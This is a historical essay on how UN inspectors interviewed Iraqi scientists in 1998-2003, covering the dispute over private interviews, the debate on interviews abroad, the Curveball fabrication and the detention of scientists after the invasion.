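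Interpreting and recording errors mattered more because inspectors tended to treat testimony like evidence in a court. They picked apart individual words and might use them later against the witness or a colleague. UNMOVIC calls this habit hazardous. An apparent contradiction between two interviews might come from a lie, a tired interpreter or a bad tape.

Its recommendations are mostly practical. Interviewers should know the subject thoroughly and agree beforehand who will ask each question and when. They should have suitable interpreters and test the recording equipment just before they start. Witnesses should be able to speak their own language, even if their English is good, so that they are less likely to misspeak. These measures would have given UNSCOM a more accurate record of what people said, but would not have protected anyone who wanted to contradict the government in front of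 a minder.

### Proving a negative

The Security Council had designed a fairly simple system in which Iraq would declare what it had and UNSCOM would check the declaration. This system broke down first in the biological field. So many of Iraq's statements were false that inspectors stopped trying to confirm them and began to investigate, using forensic methods and looking for evidence Iraq had not offered. UNSCOM complained that it had never been meant to do this kind of work.

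The change helped inspectors find what Iraq was hiding, but it also made them much harder to convince once Iraq had nothing left to hide. Iraq said it had destroyed so many records that some of its figures came from memory, guesswork or working backwards from other numbers. Inspectors wanted more precise figures and doubted the ones they got. Each time Iraq admitted something it had denied, they had more reason to suspect that its next denial was also false.

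Physical evidence could not always resolve doubts about Iraq's declarations. Iraq supported its account of one type of biological bomb with substantial documents and dug up the remains where it said it had destroyed them. This confirmed the general account but not the number of bombs, leaving an uncertainty that UNMOVIC thought was perhaps very small. The doubts about chemical bombs were much larger. In July 1998 an inspection team found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer of them in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not give it back.

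The following month Iraq argued that UNSCOM should either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq controlled the most important information and that reversing the burden of proof would create a high risk of serious error. This was reasonable given the previous seven years, but it left Iraq without a clear way to finish the process. Iraqi officials often complained that inspectors would always want more, whatever Iraq did. UNMOVIC later accepted part of this criticism, writing that making a country prove a negative leads to "enduring difficulties and unending inspections". It contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes, invited inspectors in, and had their declarations accepted.

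By 2007 UNMOVIC had concluded that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate, with a few exceptions. In 1998 inspectors could not tell the true statements from the false ones. Both came from the same officials and scientists, and by then inspectors had good reason to doubt every statement.

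## The dispute over private interviews, 2002 to 2003

Under UNSCOM, the Iraqi government could have a minder sit in on any interview. In 2002, Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to exclude minders, but the first people they asked all refused to talk without one. UNMOVIC held its first private interview on 6 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. By then, governments were arguing about whether the refusals meant that Iraq was hiding weapons, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA were dealing with reluctant witnesses in different ways.

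### The interview clause

In paragraph 5 of the resolution, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors "private access" to anyone they wished to interview, "in the mode or location of UNMOVIC's or the IAEA's choice". The clause also allowed inspectors to hold interviews inside or outside Iraq and to help witnesses and their families leave the country, according to CBS News' *Text Of U.N. Iraq Resolution*. UNMOVIC took the clause to mean that it alone decided whether an Iraqi observer could attend.

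The clause bound Iraq as a state but did not oblige individual scientists to talk, and inspectors had no means of compelling them. It was therefore unclear whether Iraq broke the resolution when a scientist declined an interview. Iraq could argue that it had provided access as long as it did not obstruct interviews. Its critics could reply that access to people who never agree to talk is useless. This mattered because, under paragraph 4, false or incomplete declarations and a failure to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach" of Iraq's obligations.

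Iraq could have met the wording of the clause by ordering its scientists to attend interviews alone, but it could have used the same authority to tell them what to say.

### The refusals of December and January

The IAEA made the first attempt at a private interview on 24 December, while inspecting the technological university in Baghdad. It asked to speak alone with Sabah Abdel Nour, a professor who had been linked to the old nuclear programme and whom it had interviewed before 1998. According to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme*, the inspectors picked a private office at random and used no cameras or recorders. Choosing the room at random presumably reduced the risk of hidden microphones.

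Abdel Nour wanted an Iraqi witness anyway. He told journalists that he had apologised and asked for someone from the National Monitoring Directorate, who sat in on the meeting, which lasted more than an hour. Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* (2002) also quotes him as saying, "We have nothing to hide in Iraq." This was true of the nuclear programme, but he could hardly have said anything else in public.

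More Iraqis refused private interviews in January. On Friday the 24th, UNMOVIC asked to see two people, who would not talk without a witness, according to UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews*. The next day, IAEA officials and representatives of the Directorate flew by helicopter to Al Jesira, a plant that had once made uranium compounds for the nuclear programme. The person the IAEA had come to see declined to speak alone, so the officials held the interview with one of the Directorate's representatives in the room.

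UNMOVIC usually called off an interview if the person refused to be seen alone. It arranged to meet people at a hotel. UN News' *UN attempts to interview Iraqis, inspections continue* describes a day when two of them each brought a companion and insisted that the companion stay. UNMOVIC interviewed neither person. Its inspectors could still talk to staff, including scientists, during site visits.

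Blix and ElBaradei raised the problem in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January. Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews and agreed to reduce the number of minders at inspections, which had reached five for each inspector, to about one. A week later Blix told the Security Council that "the pattern has not changed", as UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reports. By then UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews, and all of them would speak only with an official present or at the Directorate's premises. The Directorate supplied the minders, so interviews there would not have been very private.

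UN statements the following day differ on how many people had refused. The press statement on the IAEA's website says that UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews, while UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* gives 13. Both say that no private interview had taken place.

The lower figure, 13, is probably right for UNMOVIC. Blix had counted 11 requests, and the two statements describe two more, made on 26 and 27 January. According to Scoop, ElBaradei had told the Council about three requests by the IAEA, all unsuccessful. Those three would bring the total to 16, so the higher figure was probably a joint total that someone attributed to UNMOVIC alone, but no UN document explains the difference.

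### The first private interviews

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council on 5 February. The next day UNMOVIC interviewed a scientist in private for three and a half hours. General al-Saadi, Saddam Hussein's science adviser, announced at a press conference that private interviews were taking place. He said the scientist had agreed because of growing international pressure on Baghdad, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003).

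UNMOVIC held two more private interviews on 7 February 2003, speaking with a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* also reports that the IAEA interviewed a chemical engineer without an Iraqi witness.

All three of UNMOVIC's witnesses had previously refused its terms. They changed their minds immediately before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad for talks on 8 and 9 February, and the Iraqi government informed UNMOVIC. Three people deciding independently would be unlikely to change their minds within the same two days. Al-Saadi's explanation also fits a government decision better than a personal one, since he described pressure on the government.

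At the talks Iraq repeated its promise to encourage private interviews, but nobody else accepted UNMOVIC's terms for the next three weeks. Some people now came without a companion but still objected. UN News' *UN interview of Iraqi scientist falls through when he seeks alternate format* reports that one biological scientist "showed up for the appointment alone" but would not accept the form of the interview. UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003) reports that a missile expert made the same objection and that another biological scientist also objected to the location.

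### Tape recorders

Neither UN News report says what was wrong with the form of the interview, but the objection was probably to UNMOVIC's ban on recording. Fox News' *Iraqi Scientist Interviewed Privately* reports that most scientists refused to be interviewed alone unless they could record the conversation. The IAEA allowed this, but UNMOVIC did not, because it believed that people would speak less candidly if their government could review what they had said. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that interviews with no third party and no tape "would provide the greatest credibility".

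A witness had good reasons to want a tape of his interview. If officials later accused him of revealing a secret, he could play it to them. Without a tape he had only his word, and the government might wrongly suspect him if inspectors went on to ask about something he had never mentioned. Scientists who remembered UNSCOM's interpreters could also reasonably want their own record for accuracy.

The same tape would have made it hard for him to say anything the government wanted to keep secret. Officials could listen to it afterwards and learn as much as a minder in the room would have heard. Making recording optional would not have solved this, because officials could ask a scientist why he had chosen not to record. UNMOVIC's ban on recording meant that no scientist had to justify that choice. But scientists could still refuse the whole interview, and for most of February it was safer to refuse.

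The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes how the conditions for its interviews changed. At first, the people the IAEA asked would not talk without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone if they could tape the interview, and finally two agreed to private interviews without a tape. The IAEA chose the 17 people it interviewed and the locations, and found most of the interviews significantly helpful in understanding Iraq's remaining nuclear capabilities. Only the two untaped interviews were private by UNMOVIC's definition.

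UNMOVIC may still have been right to insist on private interviews. The IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues left from 1998, and it could check much of what it wanted to know at a factory. For example, it used interviews and an Iraqi staff list to trace the group that had developed uranium centrifuges between 1987 and 1991. Fewer than a third of them still worked at the company that had succeeded the group. Taping those interviews would have done little harm, because inspectors could visit the company and see who worked there.

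UNMOVIC needed people to tell it about the secret destruction of 1991, and an honest answer might contradict the government's account. Taped interviews were less useful for this because officials could listen to them afterwards. Even so, UNMOVIC could have held taped interviews with the people who refused its terms and treated the results with more caution. By cancelling those interviews, it lost answers it might have been able to check against documents or other witnesses.

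### How many people agreed

UNMOVIC held its next private interview, with a biologist, on the evening of 28 February. After that, people commonly agreed to be interviewed in private. On 7 March Blix reported that seven had agreed in the past week, and said that Iraq seemed to have encouraged them not to ask for a minder or a tape recording.

| Date of count | People asked | Private interviews | Source |
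|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 | UN News |
| 28 January | 13 | 0 | UN News |
| Late February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Blix |
| End of inspections, March | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Association |

The final totals come from a summary that draws on UNMOVIC's next quarterly report, published in May, and on earlier documents. They give an overall success rate of 26 per cent, but the rate rose sharply after late February. By then only three of 28 people had accepted, or 11 per cent. According to a statement on the IAEA's website on 12 March, UNMOVIC had held ten private interviews since 28 February and had been unable to hold five, a success rate of two thirds.

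Tape recorders remained a problem. According to a slightly earlier IAEA statement, a chemical researcher in one of the five failed cases insisted on using one, and the interview did not go ahead.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the daily statements. UNMOVIC had held 13 private interviews by 12 March, so it held only one more before it left on 18 March, although the number of requests rose from 38 to 54 after 7 March. Some of those requests were probably still open when the inspectors withdrew. If so, not all 40 of the requested interviews that did not take place were refusals.

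### What the refusals were taken to mean

Washington saw the refusals as a sign of concealment. Iraq had accepted a resolution that offered it a final opportunity to comply, while an American invasion force was assembling nearby. Washington reasoned that, under this pressure, a government with no banned weapons would make sure its scientists told the inspectors so. In its view, Iraq was presumably keeping its experts out of private interviews because it feared what they would say.

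But Washington also said that Iraq was intimidating its scientists. Powell told the Council that Saddam Hussein had warned them of serious consequences for themselves and their families if they revealed sensitive information. If that was true, a scientist who knew of no weapons had almost as much reason to refuse a private interview as one who did, which made the refusals easier to explain without a hidden programme.

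The Americans would reply that a government has no need to threaten witnesses who have nothing to reveal. This is less convincing for Iraq, which had many other secrets. For example, it had imported hundreds of missile engines despite the embargo. Iraq had admitted this, but an engineer might not know how much his government had declared, and could reasonably decide that it was safest to say nothing without an official present.

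Iraq maintained that the scientists were free to choose whether to be interviewed alone, and that they wanted proof of what they had said. It is believable that they wanted proof, especially as Iraq had publicly accused the inspectors of asking questions for intelligence purposes. Blix called the accusations far-fetched, but they made a private interview more dangerous, because a scientist who accepted one would spend several hours alone with people his government had accused of gathering intelligence.

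The claim that the scientists chose freely is much weaker. Three accepted private interviews just before the February talks, and a larger number did after 28 February, which suggests that they were responding to signals from the government. Some may have sincerely wanted a witness for their own protection, but the government they wanted protection from was also advising them whether to accept.

Blix and ElBaradei thought interviews were valuable but that Iraq's restrictions reduced what inspectors could learn from them. ElBaradei called interviewees' refusal to speak without an official present "a restricting factor", but said his inspectors' many workplace conversations had helped them assess Iraq's declarations. Blix found the first three private interviews informative. In March 2003 he said interviews were useful "despite remaining shortcomings", but that it was hard to rule out undue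 influence on a witness anywhere inside Iraq. He planned to ask for interviews abroad.

Neither man told the Council that the refusals proved Iraq had banned weapons. Blix treated them as a failure to cooperate and, separately, as a reason some questions were still open. His reading was the most careful at the time, and it fits what the Iraq Survey Group later found.

The private interviews settled little in the time available. In February Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons and materials in 1991. One of the last private interviews was with someone who had helped destroy chemical ingredients at Muthanna. At its early March rate of ten interviews in 13 days, UNMOVIC would have needed about three and a half months just to interview the 83 people on that list. This fits Blix's estimate, given less than two weeks before the inspections ended,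 that resolving the main disarmament questions would take months.

### Threats and coaching

After the invasion, Blix was more sceptical about the interviews than he had been in March. In the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), which covers his last briefing to the Council, he says that Iraq's totalitarian regime cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews, including the private ones. Even without a minder present, a scientist could still fear that officials had hidden a microphone in the room or would question him afterwards.

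UNMOVIC and the Iraq Survey Group later supported the general claim that scientists were afraid, but the clearest evidence of coaching, such as Rihab Taha's lies under orders, comes from the 1990s. None of this shows that an official threatened or coached any particular person who refused an interview in January 2003.

The biological staff's admissions after the invasion exposed old lies about bulk agent but did not lead investigators to any stockpile. They suggest that a scientist in 2003 might have been hiding past lies even though Iraq no longer had the weapons. If he had lied to UNSCOM, a private interview might have exposed the lie and got him into trouble with both the inspectors and his government.

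### What a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of a hidden programme only to the extent that people refuse more often when there is one, and that evidence can be weak. In an invented example, an inspector asks one scientist in each of 200 countries for a private interview, and half of the countries have a hidden weapons programme. In the 100 countries with a programme, 95 scientists refuse, while in the 100 without one, 90 refuse because they are afraid.

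The inspector now has 185 refusals, 95 of them from countries with a programme. If he knows only that a scientist has refused, the probability that the scientist's country has a programme is 95 out of 185, or about 51 per cent. It was 50 per cent before he asked, so the refusal gives him almost no information.

Many refusals could be stronger evidence than one. In this example, each refusal multiplies the odds of a programme by 95/90, or about 1.06. Sixteen refusals, the higher of the two January counts, would multiply the odds by about 2.4 and raise the probability from 50 to about 70 per cent. This holds only if the 16 people decide independently, given whether or not there is a programme. If they all refuse because of one government instruction, or because they have all heard that accepting is dangerous, their refusals together give about as much evidence as one, and the probability should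 stay close to 51 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how many scientists would refuse a private interview even if there were no weapons programme. In a country where scientists had little to fear, perhaps only 30 out of 100 would. A single refusal would then raise the probability of a programme from 50 to 76 per cent, and Washington's argument would have been much stronger than it was against Iraq.

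Washington could also have based its case on the government's behaviour rather than the motives of individual scientists. Suppose that 95 per cent of governments with a hidden programme would block private interviews under threat of war, but only 60 per cent of those without one would. If the probability of a programme was 50 per cent beforehand, it would rise to about 61 per cent once the government blocked the interviews. This argument is better because it treats the refusals as one government decision. But it falls well short of proof, and the 60 per cent is a guess about how a secretive government would behave under threat.

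An acceptance can be more informative than a refusal. In the first example, five scientists accept in countries with a programme and ten accept in countries without one, so one acceptance would lower the probability of a programme from 50 to about 33 per cent. In practice the effect might be smaller, because a government with something to hide could choose its most reliable people and rehearse them. The three acceptances in early February also seem to have had a common cause, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

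The invented figure of 90 per cent is close to what happened in Iraq at first. By late February, 25 of the 28 people UNMOVIC had asked, or 89 per cent, had not accepted its terms, and the Iraq Survey Group later found that there was no stockpile for them to reveal. The comparison is imperfect because some of the missile experts had work on prohibited designs to hide. Between 28 February and 12 March the share fell to a third. Iraq had started destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles in the meantime, but what the scientists had to conceal about chemical and biological weapons had not changed. The most likely explanation is that the government changed its advice to them.

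## Interviews abroad, asylum and the testimony of defectors

Scientists interviewed privately in Baghdad still had to live under the government they had been asked about. The United States therefore pressed inspectors to use their power under Resolution 1441 to take scientists and their families abroad for questioning, but the inspectors almost certainly never did. Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies were relying on an Iraqi engineer who had been safely in Germany for years and had invented his account of Iraq's biological weapons.

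### Who had to agree

TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* pointed out in January 2003 that the resolution did not specify where the interviews would take place, how families would get out of Iraq or what would happen if someone asked for asylum. UNMOVIC could not take scientists abroad without their consent, Iraq had to let their families cross the border, and another country had to receive them. Cyprus agreed to host interviews but refused to grant asylum. Anyone who wanted to stay abroad would have had to move on, probably to the United States or Britain, which had offered to take scientists in. Both were preparing to invade Iraq, so officials in Baghdad would probably have seen such a trip as defection to the enemy.

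The resolution also did not define a family. A scientist who left with his wife and children might still have parents, brothers and cousins in Iraq. An Iraqi defector, an engineer said to be close to several of the scientists, told ABC News that the authorities had threatened to go after the families of scientists who left to meet inspectors. His account was second-hand, but UN sources also told ABC that one scientist who met inspectors that week took an hour to stop shaking. Taking more relatives would have left fewer people exposed to reprisals, but made the departure harder to arrange and more obviously permanent.

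Even an invitation to leave Iraq could put a scientist in danger. Inspectors had taken thousands of documents from the house of a scientist named Hamza. In Dawn's *Inspectors acting like mafia*, he says that an inspector suggested he leave Iraq by pretending to take his diabetic wife abroad for treatment, which he called "the methods of the mafia". Only his account is available, and he could hardly have told journalists that he was tempted. But a scientist who received such an offer had to report it to his government or hide it, and hiding it was probably riskier.

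### Blix, Washington and Baghdad

Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defections aggressively, and that some American officials wanted to remove experts by force if they would not go voluntarily. The argument for interviews abroad was that scientists who knew about hidden weapons would not talk while Saddam Hussein could punish them and their families, so inspectors had to get both the scientists and their families out of his reach.

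At a press conference on 15 November 2002, Blix said that he understood the need for interviews abroad and that defectors had been a very important source, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. He thought most of the earlier interviews had gone rather well, though Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of witnesses. He doubted whether inspectors could take people out of Iraq without the government's permission.

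In December Blix added a moral objection, saying that inspectors were "not going to abduct anybody" and were "not serving as a defection agency". His point about abduction is hard to dispute, because a witness whom inspectors had seized would not be speaking freely, and his relatives at home would be in as much danger as if he had chosen to leave. His point about defection is less convincing, because helping a frightened witness to safety is not the same as recruiting him. But given UNSCOM's reputation for American influence, Blix had good reason to be careful.

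The power was harder to use because inviting even one scientist could have had serious political consequences. Diplomats told Dawn in December that an Iraqi refusal to hand over experts for questioning could be the final provocation needed to justify a war. They also expected the issue to divide the United States and the UN.

Iraq's stated position on interviews abroad softened in early 2003. On 10 January, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put*, a Military.com item citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Iraq would not allow its scientists to go abroad for interviews. By 14 February, Iraq had promised to encourage its citizens to accept private interviews "both inside and outside of Iraq", according to ElBaradei's statement to the Security Council, which the *Independent* printed as *Nuclear agency continues its search* (2003). The inspectors do not seem to have tested this promise.

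### Was anyone interviewed abroad?

Plans for interviews abroad were repeatedly delayed. On 24 December, RTÉ's *UN inspectors in talks with Iraqi scientists* reported that inspectors were trying to identify scientists who wanted to leave Iraq before speaking to them. TIME's sources expected the first invitations within days, and interviews before Blix reported to the Council on 27 January. But an UNMOVIC summary published by Scoop around the beginning of March states that the commission was still examining the practical arrangements. On 7 March Blix said he intended to request interviews abroad "shortly", according to PBS's *Findings of the U.N. Weapons Inspectors in Iraq*. In a statement published by the IAEA, ElBaradei spoke the same day only of "possibly interviews outside Iraq".

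The inspectors left 11 days later. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA reported in April that it had been "able to resolve the modalities" for interviews outside Iraq before inspections stopped. This means only that it had settled the arrangements. The IAEA mentions no interview abroad in its account of the 17 people it questioned, and UNMOVIC had not requested one by 7 March. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone left Iraq for an interview under the resolution.

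Interviews abroad might not have settled much anyway. A scientist would have been safer saying in Cyprus than in Baghdad that the weapons no longer existed, but inspectors would still have needed other evidence to believe him, as they had needed it with Hussein Kamel.

### The Senate's offer of residence

Late in 2002 the US Senate passed a bill to give safe haven to up to 500 Iraqi scientists and their families in exchange for information. Joseph Biden, one of its sponsors, presented it as a way to help disarm Iraq peacefully, according to Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*. The House of Representatives did not act on the bill, so its sponsors tried again with S.205.

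The Senate passed S.205 by unanimous consent on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors had left and one day after the invasion began. In *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), a statement in the Congressional Record, co-sponsor Patrick Leahy said that the scientists had so far refused to speak privately with UN inspectors. That had been true in January but no longer was by March. He may have written the statement weeks earlier, because he also described a budget bill signed in February as unfinished.

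Agres, in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*, reported that the bill would give permanent residence to any Iraqi weapons scientist willing to share information. The text, in the U.S. Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), was much stricter. The Attorney General had to find that an applicant:

- had worked at any time on an Iraqi programme to produce weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them;
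- had "critical and reliable information" about such a programme;
- had given this information to the US government, or was willing to;
- had given it to UN or IAEA inspectors, or might be willing to;
- was or would be in danger as a result;
- would serve the public interest or national security by coming.

No court could review the decision. A successful applicant first received temporary status. He had to report on his whereabouts and activities, avoid serious criminal convictions and truthfully disclose everything he knew about the weapons. He also had to give up most of his rights to contest removal from the country. If he complied, the Attorney General could grant him permanent residence, but did not have to.

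The bill was more generous to relatives. It covered spouses, married or unmarried children, parents, and any other relative the Attorney General accepted. Relatives did not count toward the limit of 500 scientists. These terms would have left fewer people behind, though officials could still turn down individual relatives.

S.205 never became law and lapsed when the 108th Congress ended. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 24 March and to an immigration subcommittee on 5 May, the last action shown on LegiList. *Immigration Legislation and Issues in the 108th Congress* (Bruno, Wasem and colleagues, 2004), a June 2004 report for members of Congress, listed no action after the Senate vote. The bill's failure did not affect the UN inspections, which were already over, and Leahy thought many of the scientists would surely qualify for asylum or refugee status under existing law.

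The requirement for "critical" information could have worked against honest applicants. A chemist who truthfully said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 was giving very important information, but the officials judging it belonged to a government that was sure the weapons existed. They might have thought he was lying or knew nothing useful. Applicants could have realized that they would seem more valuable if they described a hidden factory.

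### Curveball

The best-documented false testimony about Iraq's weapons came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans code-named Curveball. The main source on him is the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong. The commission does not identify the foreign service that handled him, but the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* names it as Germany's.

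Al-Janabi said that Iraq had built mobile biological-agent factories to evade inspectors, and that one had started production in 1997. He claimed to have helped design them and to have been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

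These reports changed the assessment of American intelligence agencies, which had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In their joint estimate of October 2002, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had them, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. Colin Powell used the claims about mobile factories in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that any such factories had existed. Coalition forces found two suspicious trailers, and al-Janabi identified some of their components from photographs, but the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

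The estimate attributed the claim to several sources, which made the evidence look much broader than it was. Apart from al-Janabi there were only three, with one report each. One of them later withdrew his statement. Another had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the DIA warned other agencies that this source was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Powell also used it in his speech. A DIA official who knew about the warning had attended the preparatory meetings but did not realise that the information came from the same man.

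### The checks on his story

The DIA's human intelligence service did not try to establish whether al-Janabi was truthful. It considered itself only a "conduit" and left the matter to analysts, who found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible. But a chemical engineer could describe a plausible plant without having seen one. He later told Chulov and Pidd (2011), in *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war*, that the Germans had even given him a chemical engineering handbook to help them communicate.

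Other checks produced clear warnings, some years before the war. The second row below comes from Chulov and Pidd, and the others come from the commission.

| Date | Check | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met him | He spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none, and seemed to have a hangover | The official told the CIA informally, and put the concerns in writing the day before Powell's speech |
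| Mid-2000 | German officials questioned his former boss | The boss denied the trucks and the fatal accident | Al-Janabi says he gave way when confronted, but the Germans came back to him in 2002 |
| 2001 | Satellite images | A wall blocked the route the trailers supposedly took | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall as a deception |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service reviewed his reports | It noted inconsistencies and behaviour typical of fabricators, but believed much of his account | CIA analysts kept their confidence in him |
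| Summer and autumn 2003 | Investigators questioned people in Iraq | The supposed designers had never heard of him, and he had lost his job in 1995 | Some analysts concluded that he had made everything up, but CIA managers stood by him |
| January 2004 | Travel records | He was abroad when he claimed to be working on the project | Most analysts stopped believing him |
| March 2004 | The CIA questioned him directly | He could not explain the contradictions | The CIA recalled his reports in May |

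Before the invasion, investigators could not easily have interviewed his colleagues in Iraq. But the satellite images and his former boss's denial were already available, and German officials had collected the denial themselves.

In autumn 2002 a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that al-Janabi had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this publicly. CIA officers argued about al-Janabi's reliability in December, and the analyst who believed him prevailed. Accounts conflict over what the agency's leaders then heard. The commission was confident that the doubts reached the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in some form, though he did not remember a warning. It found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts on to Powell.

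The commission blamed poor methods and management, and found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the prewar assessments. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to the commission's account, near the end of its chapter on Iraq, of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned al-Janabi's reliability. One of them had reported these doubts from Iraq in 2003, so the account may help explain why the CIA took so long to correct its prewar errors, though not why it made them.

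### Why he lied

The CIA hypothesized that al-Janabi wanted permanent asylum. In December 2002, one of its officers had noticed that he was more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement and less helpful once he no longer did. She suspected he had been "embellishing, a bit".

Al-Janabi told Chulov and Pidd that he had invented the mobile factories to bring down Saddam Hussein. He admitted the fabrication again to the BBC in 2012, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). He denies that his asylum case had anything to do with it, according to Logan (2011) in *Ein Haus der Lüge*. International Business Times' *Janabi (Curveball) admits to lying about Iraqi biological weapons program* repeats his claim that Germany had granted him asylum about three weeks before its intelligence officers first approached him.

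He told Chulov and Pidd that the Germans approached him after 13 March 2000, but the DIA was already circulating his reports that January. If he was talking before he had asylum, his defence fails. He also says that in 2002 German officials hinted that his pregnant wife might not be able to join him from Spain unless he cooperated. If so, he had a strong reason not to withdraw his story even after his own status was secure. He may have wanted both asylum and the end of the regime, since the same lie served both purposes.

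### Combining asylum with checks

Asylum should depend on a witness's past work and the danger he faces, not on how alarming his information is. S.205 already required officials to consider both. Without its test of "critical" information, a scientist who said that a programme had ended could have qualified on the same terms as one who said it continued. Some places would have gone to people with little to tell, but officials could have limited this by giving priority to those who had held important jobs.

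Investigators should check the witness's biography before they rely on his testimony. They can compare his claimed job with inspectors' lists and captured documents, and the dates he gives with travel records. While the government he fled is still in power, questioning colleagues who are still there may endanger his family. Officials wanted to conceal al-Janabi's identity because they feared Iraq would kill the relatives he had left there. Former colleagues who are already abroad are safer to question, as long as investigators do not reveal why they are asking.

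Under S.205 a scientist had to tell the truth to keep his status. Officials who wrongly disbelieved an honest man could have sent him back, and a liar would have had a reason never to correct himself. A better rule would let witnesses correct their statements without losing protection, and would remove only those whom independent evidence showed to have lied deliberately. Even they should not be sent back to a government that might kill them.

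The people who rely on the testimony should also be able to question the witness themselves. UN inspectors could have done this in Cyprus, whereas the CIA waited four years to question al-Janabi. Those who use the testimony need to know which reports come from the same person, so that they can withdraw them all if he lied. The DIA now attaches a warning to the original reports in such cases. But when the commission reported in 2005, American agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which finished assessments and briefings had used a particular source.

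## Detention and questioning after the invasion

American officials expected Iraq's scientists to reveal hidden weapons once Saddam Hussein was gone. But few came forward, and those in custody did not change their accounts, according to Linzer (2003) in *Baghdad scientists hesitate to talk of weapons programs*.

UN inspectors had been unable to make scientists talk, but the Americans could detain them. A scientist no longer had to worry about what a minder would report, but his freedom now depended on the people questioning him or on their superiors, who might release him, help him leave Iraq or put him on trial.

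### The blacklist

American commanders and intelligence agencies drew up a "blacklist" of wanted Iraqis before the war. It had over 300 names, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI* (2005). Some people were on it for their weapons work, others because they kept the regime in power, were responsible for its past actions or could influence the fighting. Charles Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy chairman who took over the weapons search from David Kay in January 2004, thought it was a poor list because it left out some "very despicable individuals" but included many technocrats and even opponents of Saddam Hussein.

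Only the top 55 names on the wanted list were public, printed on a deck of cards. Others who had worked on the weapons could not find out whether they were wanted, so many experts hid. Almost all the most senior experts were eventually captured or surrendered, often expecting to be home soon. By March 2005, coalition forces had detained 105 people from the list. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) says 105 scientists and officials were still in custody, but the ISG was counting everyone on the list detained up to then, including some it had released early on.

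Many experts were never in custody. In May 2003 American and British intelligence officers were knocking on scientists' doors in Baghdad, according to the Southeast Missourian's *World digest* (2003), and the ISG later left some people free if they agreed to come in when called. Duelfer, in *Finding the Truth*, his article for a CIA journal, recalls that most of the experts were willing to help at first. They began to avoid the ISG after American officials made what he calls "ill-advised public statements" that weapons technicians might face trial. As the insurgency grew, they also feared reprisals for cooperating.

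### Amer al-Saadi and Rihab Taha

General al-Saadi surrendered on 12 April 2003, three days after American troops pulled down Saddam Hussein's statue in Baghdad. He brought a German television crew and told them, "There were no weapons of mass destruction, and time will bear me out."

The Mail & Guardian's *Being right on WMD is no consolation to Iraqi scientist* (2004) describes al-Saadi's life a year later in a prison at Baghdad airport. He was in solitary confinement, with an hour's exercise a day and no newspapers, radio or television. The Americans classed him as an enemy prisoner of war, which let them hold him without a lawyer or family visits. His wife, Helma, could send him one page a month through the Red Cross, but only about family matters, so she could not tell him that Kay now agreed with him. He wrote to her that his "handlers" had asked higher authorities to release him, but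 that the decision seemed to be political.

This was only his own account, but Kay's is consistent with it. In *David Kay, Hans Blix question U.S. detention of a dozen Iraqi scientists*, a September 2004 Associated Press report in Northern Nevada Business Weekly, Kay says that the scientists had no substantial new intelligence to offer by the time he left in December 2003, and that he had told the military he saw no reason to hold them. Al-Saadi was still in custody when the report appeared. He was probably released in January 2005, though that date is less certain than the date of his surrender.

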